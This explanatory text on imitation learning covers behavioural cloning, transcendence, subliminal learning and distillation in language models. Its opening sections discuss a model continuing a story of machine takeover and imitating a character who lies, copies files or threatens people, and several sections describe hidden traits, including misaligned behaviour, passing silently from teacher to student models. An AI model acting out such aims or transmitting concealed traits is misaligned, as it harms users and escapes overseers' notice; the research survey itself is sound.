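Adding a reward to an imitator may remove whatever safety it had. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell studied reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from an imitator's behaviour, and concluded that the penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent. So Cohen and Hutter's case for imitators doesn't automatically apply to the chat models that developers build from them.

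### Taking on a character's aims

A language model can also reproduce the aims of fictional characters. In Gwern Branwen's 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, this goes wrong when an imitator starts to treat its recent output as part of a story about a superintelligence, and continues that story by doing what the character would do. Branwen considered this scenario plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

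Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has no basis for predicting a story about a machine taking over the world unless somebody starts one. Even then, they argue, it would be predicting what a human author would write. The author can write that the machine took over the world, but the text won't contain a working plan because the author doesn't know one.

This reply is about taking over the world, and it applies less well to smaller harms. Human authors know how a character might lie, copy a file or threaten somebody. If the model's output controls real software, continuing the story could mean doing these things. The model would still be reproducing behaviour, and it might drop the character's aim as soon as the text changed, but the harm could be the same as if the model had that aim.

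*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. The paper itself studies a stranger effect, in which a model acquires a behaviour from training examples that appear to have nothing to do with that behaviour.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a model acquires another model's preference from data that doesn't mention that preference. In their main experiment, they told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered its answers to remove any reference to owls, then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to choose owls when asked about its favourite animal.

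Researchers have found the effect with code and written reasoning as well as numbers, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds seven tasks. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which hidden traits survived paraphrasing and even passed through text whose meaning contradicted them. The traits can include misaligned behaviour as well as preferences for animals.

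A tiny invented network with weights w₁ and w₂ shows how this can happen. Its answer to a number question is w₁ + w₂, and its score for owls is w₂. Training the teacher raises its w₂ by 1, so its number answers also rise by 1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match those answers. Its training splits the increase equally between w₁ and w₂, so its owl score rises by 0.5, although none of its examples involved owls.

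If the student started as a different network, its number answer might be w₁ − w₂. Matching the teacher would then lower w₂ by 0.5, and the student's score for owls would fall. Cloud and colleagues show that in larger networks, too, a student that starts close enough to its teacher moves towards the teacher's trait. Their theory assumes a single small training step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) presents evidence from networks trained on handwritten digits that this movement continues over many steps.

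Early experiments suggested that the effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), for example, reports that it doesn't occur when they start from different ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using versions of Pythia, a small language model. They compared students of biased teachers with control students, which were trained on numbers from a model without the bias. They counted how many of the biased teachers' students gave the animal their teacher favoured a higher probability than any control did.

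| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is therefore much stronger when the models share a starting model, but it does not require one. The 19% is still far more than chance would produce, though most of those gains were tiny. The effect also appeared weakly between Pythia and another family of models, OLMo.

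The effect is therefore mainly a concern when developers train one model on another's outputs. Human writers don't share starting weights with a language model, so these experiments give little reason to expect models to absorb writers' hidden preferences in the same way.

The students reproduced a preference when questioned. The experiments didn't test whether a student would make an effort to help owls, so they don't show that it had acquired a goal. The preference can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard opening instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." When the test included the same instruction, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Without it, the share was only 12.9%. A system that pursued an outcome for its own sake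 would probably not stop when an unrelated instruction was removed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, investigated what the student copies. They averaged the difference between the teacher's internal activity with and without the instruction to love an animal. The result was a steering vector, which can be added to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student almost eliminated the transfer of the preference. When the vector was added to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers passed on the preference. Students also learned to imitate random vectors with no recognisable meaning. This suggests that a student copies a change in the teacher's internal activity, whether or not the change amounts to a preference.

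Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in ordinary training. Two groups, Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues, found the effect only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights, but in a much smaller model.

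They also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that appeared as often as in the teacher's output but were unrelated to the question or to each other. In Pythia, these lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference, so the frequency of the numbers may explain much of the effect. In OLMo they passed on only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers, or their connection with the question, must matter more there.

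## When a copy outperforms those it copies

A copy can lose some of what its demonstrator does. If it loses the mistakes, it may do better than the demonstrator.

### Steadier than the pilot

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues built an autopilot from logs of simulator flights. A learning program turned the logs into a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is the left wing low?" and "Is it still dropping?" that ends in an action. The autopilot then had to follow a strict flight plan. Donald Michie, a co-author, named the method "behavioural cloning" in 1993.

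*Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) describes an autopilot, made of 72 learned behaviours, for a simulated F-16 fighter. Separate sets of rules handled controls such as the rudder, elevators and thrust, and a flight plan switched the autopilot from one stage of the mission to the next. The autopilot flew the plane "under tighter control" than the person whose flying it had copied. Michie and Camacho call this the clean-up effect, which researchers had first noticed in pole balancing.

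Suppose, for example, that the log contains 100 moments when the left wing is slightly low. The pilot corrects this 90 times and, through inattention, does nothing the other ten times. If the tree treats all 100 moments alike, it outputs the most common action, so the autopilot corrects every time. A larger tree could reproduce the ten lapses by testing more conditions, such as the exact altitude. But learning programs usually prune branches that rest on only a few examples, which tends to remove the lapses.

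Averaging has a similar effect when the action is a number, such as how far to move the stick. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by giving the average of the recorded movements, so corrections that were too large cancel corrections that were too small. But neither pruning nor averaging removes a habit, so if the pilot always starts turning too late, the autopilot will too.

The effect is also unreliable. Bratko (1997) reports in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* that researchers had seen it occasionally in every task they tried, including flying, operating cranes and machining metal with electric sparks. However, nobody could guarantee that a given set of recordings would produce a successful clone, and clones often failed when the task changed.

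Bratko also describes a student, Andrej Zalar, who had learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart while bringing the cart to the middle of its track. He and another student spent about a week writing programs to do what they did, but none completed the task. They said that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably not aware of. Zalar later recorded two careful runs and gave ten seconds of each to a learning program, which produced several successful controllers after heavy pruning. He had given the machine a skill he couldn't write down, which is hard to reconcile with the old idea that a designer must already have in mind whatever a program does. One controller also worked quite differently from him, reversing the push on the cart about five times as often.

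### Taking the most common move

A copy trained on many demonstrators can outperform them when their mistakes differ. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among six other moves, with 10% choosing each. A copy that reproduces these frequencies, as behaviour cloning encourages, finds the best move 40% of the time, the same as the players. A copy that instead picks the most common move finds the best one every time, even though most players miss it.

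Now suppose the other 60% all make the same mistake. The copy that samples still finds the best move 40% of the time, but the one that picks the most common move never does.

Language models have a setting called temperature, written τ, that covers everything between these two copies. It replaces each probability p with

p^(1/τ) / (the sum of p^(1/τ) over all the options)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, a higher one evens them out, and a temperature close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the most common option. These are the chances of the best move in the two examples:

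| Temperature | Mistakes scattered over six moves | Everyone else makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30% | 43% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) work out in *Transcendence* when lowering the temperature helps. They define a model as "transcending" its demonstrators if its average reward is higher than the best demonstrator's on the same test. This can't happen at a temperature of 1 if all the demonstrators are equally likely to have supplied the action in any given situation, because a perfect copy then earns the average of their rewards, which can't be higher than the best demonstrator's.

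At a low temperature, a copy can outperform even a single demonstrator. For example, a player might choose at random from 20 legal moves nine times out of ten, and otherwise play the best move. The best move then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145, and every other move has 0.045. The player is right 14.5% of the time, while a perfect copy that always picks the most likely move is always right. This is an idealised case of the clean-up effect, because real players don't make their mistakes at random.

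A copy can also outperform its demonstrators by combining their different strengths. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of position, and each of four players has mastered a different kind and guesses at random among ten moves in the other three. Each player is right 32.5% of the time overall. In any position, one player always chooses the best move and the other three each choose it a tenth of the time, so it makes up 32.5% of the players' choices, while every other move makes up only 7.5%. A copy that always picks the most common move is therefore right in all four kinds of position.

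### Chess models trained on weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, using games people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three networks called ChessFormers, with 50 million weights each, to predict the next character in a written record of a game. The networks received no picture of the board, no rules and no player ratings. One learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. On the usual rating scales, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the points.

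Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A network that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded those rating limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

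To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the first network had played at a temperature of 0.001. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by over 5 points in some positions. The researchers think a weak player would have blundered away a reasonable game in these positions.

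The network still played Stockfish's top move only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at a temperature of 1. So the most common move among weak players was usually not the best one, but it was good enough to beat them, probably because different players blunder in different ways.

The researchers suspected that the third network failed because its games were less varied. They measured the entropy of the moves people chose in positions that had come up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, and found that it fell as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

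This explanation is plausible, but three networks are not much evidence for it. Two of them reached about 1500 and the third didn't get past it. The same would happen if a network of this size, playing without a board, couldn't play much better than 1500 whatever it copied. The measure of variety also covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once in the data.

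Variety isn't enough either. If players choose many different moves but hardly any choose the best one, the most common move will still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial task, where five simulated experts sorted examples into ten classes. The model beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that sampling adds errors, but not that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text.

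### Learning from people who know different things

Unlike chess players, who have to move in every position they reach, writers can choose their subjects. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, and is more often right about it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to extend the earlier theory. They call the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising", and add "skill selection", in which the model reproduces what the people who know a subject write about it, and "skill generalization", in which it combines knowledge that no one person has in full.

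Suppose the lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and the cryptographer is the other way round. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each of them writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a copy that reproduces their frequencies is right

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%

of the time on both subjects. It beats them both without lowering the temperature. If they had written equally about everything, it would have scored 60%, as they do.

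For two writers, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy that reproduces frequencies can beat both only if the average of

(a's success − b's success) × (a's share of the text − b's share of the text)

over the test questions is above zero. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for each subject. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because one writer may be so much better than the other that mixing them only does harm.

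To test the theory, they built a collection of facts structured like real ones from Wikidata, an online database, but with invented names, so no model could have learned them already. Each simulated expert had a partly wrong version of the collection and wrote paragraphs of simple sentences based on it. GPT-2, a small language model, learned from these paragraphs.

In the first test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. After training on 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 its score stayed close to that of a single expert. For a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the correct answer and 80 give a wrong one, but the wrong answers are spread over many names, so the correct answer is usually the most common.

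The second test gave the experts specialities. Each knew 1% or 10% of the facts overall, concentrated in certain areas, and wrote down a fact with probability

α × (the expert's accuracy in that area) + (1 − α)

With α = 1, an expert with 5% accuracy in an area wrote down only 5% of that area's facts. With α = 0.8, this rose to 24%, so the experts wrote much more about things they didn't know. The model became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts, and did better the closer α was to 1. Real people sometimes write about subjects they don't understand, so how well selection works on real text depends on how often they do.

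### Combining facts that nobody knew together

In both of those tests, somebody knew each answer, but the third test asked questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know which town a novelist was born in and another might know which river runs through that town, but neither would know which river runs through the novelist's birthplace.

Abreu and colleagues used a larger model for this, Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, and the experts made no mistakes. The training text included up to 80,000 examples that each combined two facts known to a single expert. The test questions combined facts from different experts.

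The model had learned nearly all the single facts, but with the full set of examples it answered only 34% of the combined questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as always giving the most common answer to the second half of the question, would have scored 20%. Adding examples raised the score steadily, but the supply was limited because each expert knew few facts that could be combined. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%.

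Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised the score to more than 60%. The researchers point out that this makes the problem much easier, because once the model has written the name of the town, it only has to answer a question about the town's river, and one of the experts knew the answer. No expert could answer the original question, so much of the gain came from splitting it into two questions that individual experts could answer.

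### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Predicting the record may also require more skill than its writers had. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The writer can choose 211 and 307, multiply them, and put the answer, 64,777, first. A model that predicts the page from left to right has to find the primes from the product, which is much harder than multiplying them.

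There are 143 three-digit primes. If each number counts as one token, a model that spreads its guesses evenly over all of them has a loss of 4.96 on the first prime. A model that can factorise the product has to guess only which of the two primes comes first, so its loss is 0.69. Both models can get the second prime by division. A model can therefore lower its loss by learning to factorise, a skill the writer never used.

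A product of two primes, unlike the recordings of the guard and the two doors, contains all the information the model needs, so the model only has to do the calculation.

Yudkowsky gives more ordinary examples. A scientific paper describes an experiment and then reports its results, which a model has to predict without doing the experiment as the scientists did. People may spend days on a text that a model has to predict with a fixed number of steps per token. They also make mistakes, and predicting which mistake somebody will make can take more understanding than making it. An actress who could predict your mistakes would reproduce them when playing you, but that wouldn't make her as error-prone as you.

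He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do. He doesn't claim that they succeed, and writes that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than a person in many ways and that no GPT would factorise large numbers this way.

His title contrasts prediction with imitation, although the model minimises the same loss in both cases. He uses "imitation" to mean producing something that could pass for a person's work. A program could easily do this with the list of primes by choosing the primes first, as the writer did.

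One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* rightly objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about what the trained model is.

The same commenter objected to the comparison with being human. People don't do everything they try perfectly either, and a more intelligent person would do better at most of it. Another comment argued that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting the signals from your own retinas well enough to get through the day is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but only because the required standard is lower.

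The most important objection is that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular model will reach, which depends more on the model's design and its limited size and computing time. A defender replied that the post was meant to answer people who thought models must stop at human level because humans wrote the text. For that purpose, the defender argued, it is enough that improving beyond human level still lowers the loss. The critic disputed one step in the reasoning but not this conclusion.

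The defender is right about what the post needed to show, but the objection matters more to anyone who wants to know what training will produce. Suppose one token in ten million is a prime factor that follows its product. Learning to factorise products of three-digit primes would reduce the loss on each of those tokens by 4.27, which lowers the average loss by about 0.0000004. Training could easily use the model's limited capacity for more common patterns that reduce the average loss more. It is much more likely to produce a skill that helps with a lot of text, such as working out how much an author knows.

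A model that predicts better than any person won't necessarily perform better than one, because it still has to reproduce a beginner's blunders when it continues a beginner's chess game. To get better moves, someone has to ask the model for a stronger player's game, lower the temperature or train it further. One commenter remarked that by 2024 the question no longer mattered in practice, because developers had stopped training their models only to predict human text.

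### What each route needs

| How the copy gets ahead | What the recordings must contain | What the copy must do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one person's lapses | Mistakes that are occasional and irregular | Take the usual action instead of matching frequencies |
| Pooling many people | A best answer that is also the most common one | The same |
| Following whoever knows | People who mostly write about what they know | Recognise the subject |
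| Combining knowledge | Examples of facts combined, or of intermediate steps | Learn a general way to combine them |
| Predicting difficult text | Text that determines what comes next in a way that is hard to work out | Find the calculation, and use it for more than reproducing the author |

Some of these routes lead to answers that nobody in the training data knew. But Abreu and colleagues note that their classification doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

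None of these routes lets a copy check an answer that isn't in the record. Prime factors listed on a web page can correct a model's guess only because somebody wrote them down. In backgammon, more recorded games would only have made a copy more likely to play the experts' inferior opening move. TD-Gammon avoided that move because its training depended on who won.

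## Imitation as the first stage of training language models and robots

Developers of today's language models use both methods Tesauro compared. They train a network to copy text, then reward it for answers that pass a check. Copying comes first because a network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution to a maths problem, so training would have nothing to reward. TD-Gammon could skip this stage because even random players eventually finish a game of backgammon, and one of them wins.

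### From human text to checked answers

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, learned from 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does, so developers usually train it next on example answers. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Reinforcement learning usually comes last.

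The Chinese company DeepSeek tried leaving out the example answers. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that examples of human reasoning would keep the model from finding better methods, much as Tesauro thought expert games had passed on the experts' mistakes. They chose problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check, and trained the model like this:

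1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
3. The computer works out each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. It changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A small penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a recent version of itself.

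Suppose all 16 answers are in the right format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and training doesn't favour any of the answers. The model can therefore learn from a problem only if it already solves that problem occasionally.

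DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and it went back over its working more often, sometimes after writing "wait". DeepSeek hadn't fine-tuned it on examples of this behaviour, although the pretraining text probably contained some.

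DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because the rewards didn't penalise either fault. DeepSeek therefore put imitation back in, and trained the final model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This made the model slightly less accurate.
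3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). They included the best of the model's own answers.
4. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, partly with rewards from networks that score how helpful and safe an answer is.

In the third stage, the model learns to imitate its own answers, but only those that passed a selection, a check that ordinary behaviour cloning lacks. In the fourth stage, DeepSeek used the helpfulness scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer can teach a model to exploit their flaws.

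Later stages can also undo some of the gains from earlier ones. In Alibaba's tests of Qwen3-32B, the training after the reasoning stage raised the model's instruction-following score from 73.0 to 85.0 but lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, from 83.8 to 81.4.

### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Developers who can't afford all these stages can copy a model that has already gone through them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that a copy can be useful even if it is no better than its demonstrator, because a compact network may be much faster and cheaper to run.

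Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach soon after ChatGPT appeared, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT's answers from the web, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared, and trained open models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights to give the same answers. About 70 people compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal or better.

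Tests with definite answers gave a very different result. These are the scores of two copies on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The general conversations made both models worse at answering factual questions and did not improve their scores on tests of programming and general knowledge.

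The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT itself answered a second time, it used a list again in 83% of cases. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a copy explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an introduction, a list and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss this, and GPT-4 showed the same tendencies when the researchers used it as a judge.

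Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than the open models, and imitating its answers taught the open models to sound knowledgeable without giving them the knowledge. The same problem arises with the little-known painter's birthplace. The researchers concluded that developers of open models should build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers.

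The paper's results are less discouraging than its title. Training on questions like those in the test closed 36% of the smaller model's gap to ChatGPT and 64% of the larger model's. The copies also produced less toxic text, because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. So imitation worked where the copied answers covered the task, and for habits that required little knowledge.

### Copying the working as well as the answer

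Two years later, copying a stronger model produced much better results. DeepSeek released smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) says that those based on Qwen2.5, an earlier Alibaba model, learned from about 800,000 samples. It also reports DeepSeek's claim that these copies outperformed small models the company had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

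Alibaba tested five of the copies for its Qwen3 report. These are the results for three of them, and for ordinary chat models from the same families and of the same sizes:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | C-Eval (Chinese exams) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 6.3 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying R1 | 50.4 | 66.4 | 50.4 | 59.0 |
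| Qwen2.5 14B, chat version | 15.2 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, copying R1 | 69.7 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat version | 18.8 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, copying R1 | 72.6 | 88.2 | 82.2 | 72.5 |

These three copies scored 44 to 55 points higher in mathematics, but only four or five points higher on one knowledge test and about the same on the other. They were clearly worse at following instructions. The chat versions had been through different training, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison, but it fits the earlier finding that a copy improves mainly at what the copied text covers.

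The copied text differed from ChatGPT's 2023 answers in several ways. Probably the most important difference is that DeepSeek-R1 writes out its working, including false starts and corrections, so a model trained on its text can learn the procedure as well as the result. The network that learned a maze program's search had the same advantage over the one that learned only its first steps. DeepSeek had also selected the samples, whereas people had posted ChatGPT's answers online whether or not they were right.

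Mathematics is also easier to learn by imitation than factual knowledge. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, apart from methods that were already in a good base model's pretraining data. A model that hasn't learned where a painter was born can't work it out by reasoning.

The two projects also used different amounts of data and different base models. If the 800,000 samples averaged 1,000 tokens, they contained 800 million tokens, over five times as many as the largest set of ChatGPT answers. Because the projects differed in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

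### The student writes and the teacher grades

A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's text is trained to continue only text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. In use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, so its errors can compound. On-policy distillation addresses this much as DAgger does, by using training text generated by the model being trained.

*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, explains the method. The student, usually the smaller model, writes an answer. The teacher then reads the same answer and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to choose that token at that point. If p is the probability the student gave the token and q is the teacher's, the reward for the token is

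log q − log p

Suppose the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The reward is −1.61, so training makes the student less likely to choose that token at that point in the text. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is 1.10 and the token becomes more likely. The teacher only has to process the student's text once, whereas DAgger's demonstrator has to supply the right action in every situation the copy reaches.

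Both kinds of distillation would make the student identical to the teacher if the student could match it perfectly. When it can't, they lead to different compromises. Suppose a teacher steers past a table on the left 49.5% of the time and on the right 49.5% of the time, and hits it 1% of the time. A very limited student can either choose evenly among the three, or go left 98% of the time and do each of the other two 1% of the time. These are the two divergences, where lower is better:

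| Student's policy | Averaged over the teacher's choices | Averaged over the student's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among the three | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Nearly always left | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Copying the teacher's text minimises the first divergence, so it favours the even policy, which hits the table a third of the time. On-policy distillation minimises the second and favours going left. Researchers call the second approach "mode-seeking" because the student concentrates on something the teacher often does instead of covering everything it does. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) lists mode-seeking among the method's advantages, along with fewer compounding errors.

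On-policy distillation can be seen as reinforcement learning with the teacher supplying the reward. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) shows that this is exactly true if each token gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. A common alternative compares the student's and teacher's probabilities separately at each position and ignores how each token affects later ones.

The main practical advantage of distillation is that it provides more feedback. Ordinary reinforcement learning might give a 5,000-token solution a single reward for its final answer, without showing which step was wrong, whereas a teacher can give feedback on every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this difference to explain why distillation needs so much less computing.

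### What on-policy distillation costs

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights that had already learned from a teacher's text. The figures are the company's own. Those in brackets count a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts was right:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|
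| Starting model | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | not given |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing. It also did better on four other tests, including ones of mathematics, programming and science. But the 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, and Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models had gone through reinforcement learning themselves. Distillation therefore saves the most computing for a developer who already has a strong model and wants several smaller ones.

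Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, later repeated Alibaba's recipe and also found it much cheaper than reinforcement learning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) records one such experiment from a post about the method. Copying the teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts brought a Qwen3 model to 60% on AIME 2024, and by extrapolation the model would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. On-policy distillation took it from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps, at between a ninth and a thirtieth of the estimated cost of getting there by copying, depending on whether the cost of the teacher's answers is included.

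In the same post, a student trained for 20 steps on one repeated prompt came close to its teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on a single problem would tend to teach the model that problem's answer. But a teacher's score for each token depends on how the student reasons, so even one problem can supply a lot of varied feedback.

Developers have since extended the method to earlier stages of training. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it between pretraining and fine-tuning. The student is given part of an ordinary document and generates up to 512 tokens to continue it. At each position, the teacher scores the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. The method doesn't need correct answers to check against, so it can use text on any subject.

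### Stronger teachers that don't help

A better teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. Li, Zuo and colleagues investigated why in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), mainly using mathematics problems and models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

In one experiment, researchers trained the same small base model separately with two teachers that had similar test scores. One was a chat model and the other was a base model that had gone through reinforcement learning. The student learned more from the second teacher, whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's from the start. The overlap with the chat model caught up later in training, but the scores of the student it taught didn't.

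They also tested whether the teacher needs skills that are new to the student. Their student was the 1.5-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's text. The 7-billion-weight version, trained in the same way, scored higher but taught the student little. After the larger model had further reinforcement learning, the student closed a much bigger share of the gap between their scores.

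Li and colleagues took a version of the small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it with its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. When they instead used the 7-billion-weight model as the teacher, the student's scores fell to the same level, even though this teacher had scored slightly higher than the student at the start.

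On-policy distillation therefore copies how a teacher chooses tokens, not its ability to get answers right. The larger teacher probably scored higher because of abilities that came with its size. On the student's text, it made almost the same choices as the small teacher, so the student had only its habits to copy. The reward measures only agreement with the teacher, not whether the answer is correct. Hidden preferences can pass from teacher to student for a similar reason.

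Fine-tuning the student on some of the teacher's answers first helped by making the two models behave more alike. Using prompts from the teacher's training also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied, so the researchers recommend mixing in other prompts.

Long answers remain difficult. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores became less reliable further into an answer, and that training became unstable at the later tokens first. This is probably because a long answer by the student looks less and less like anything the teacher would write, so the text becomes unfamiliar to the teacher too. DAgger's guarantee has a similar weakness, because it depends on a demonstrator who can recover from the copy's mistakes. This could be a serious limit for models that work on a task for hours.

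### Imitation and reinforcement learning from the same start

Alibaba's comparison suggests that imitation is better than reinforcement learning, but other comparisons suggest the opposite. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu and colleagues, is the best known. It compared further supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), both starting from a model that had already had some fine-tuning. The tasks included an arithmetic card game and navigating real streets from pictures. The researchers then changed the tasks' rules or appearance, for example by counting a king as 13 instead of 10.

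Reinforcement learning improved the models' performance on both the original and the changed tasks. Fine-tuning mostly taught the models the original rules, and they did badly when the rules changed. Reinforcement learning also made the models better at recognising what was in the pictures, although the reward depended only on the outcome.

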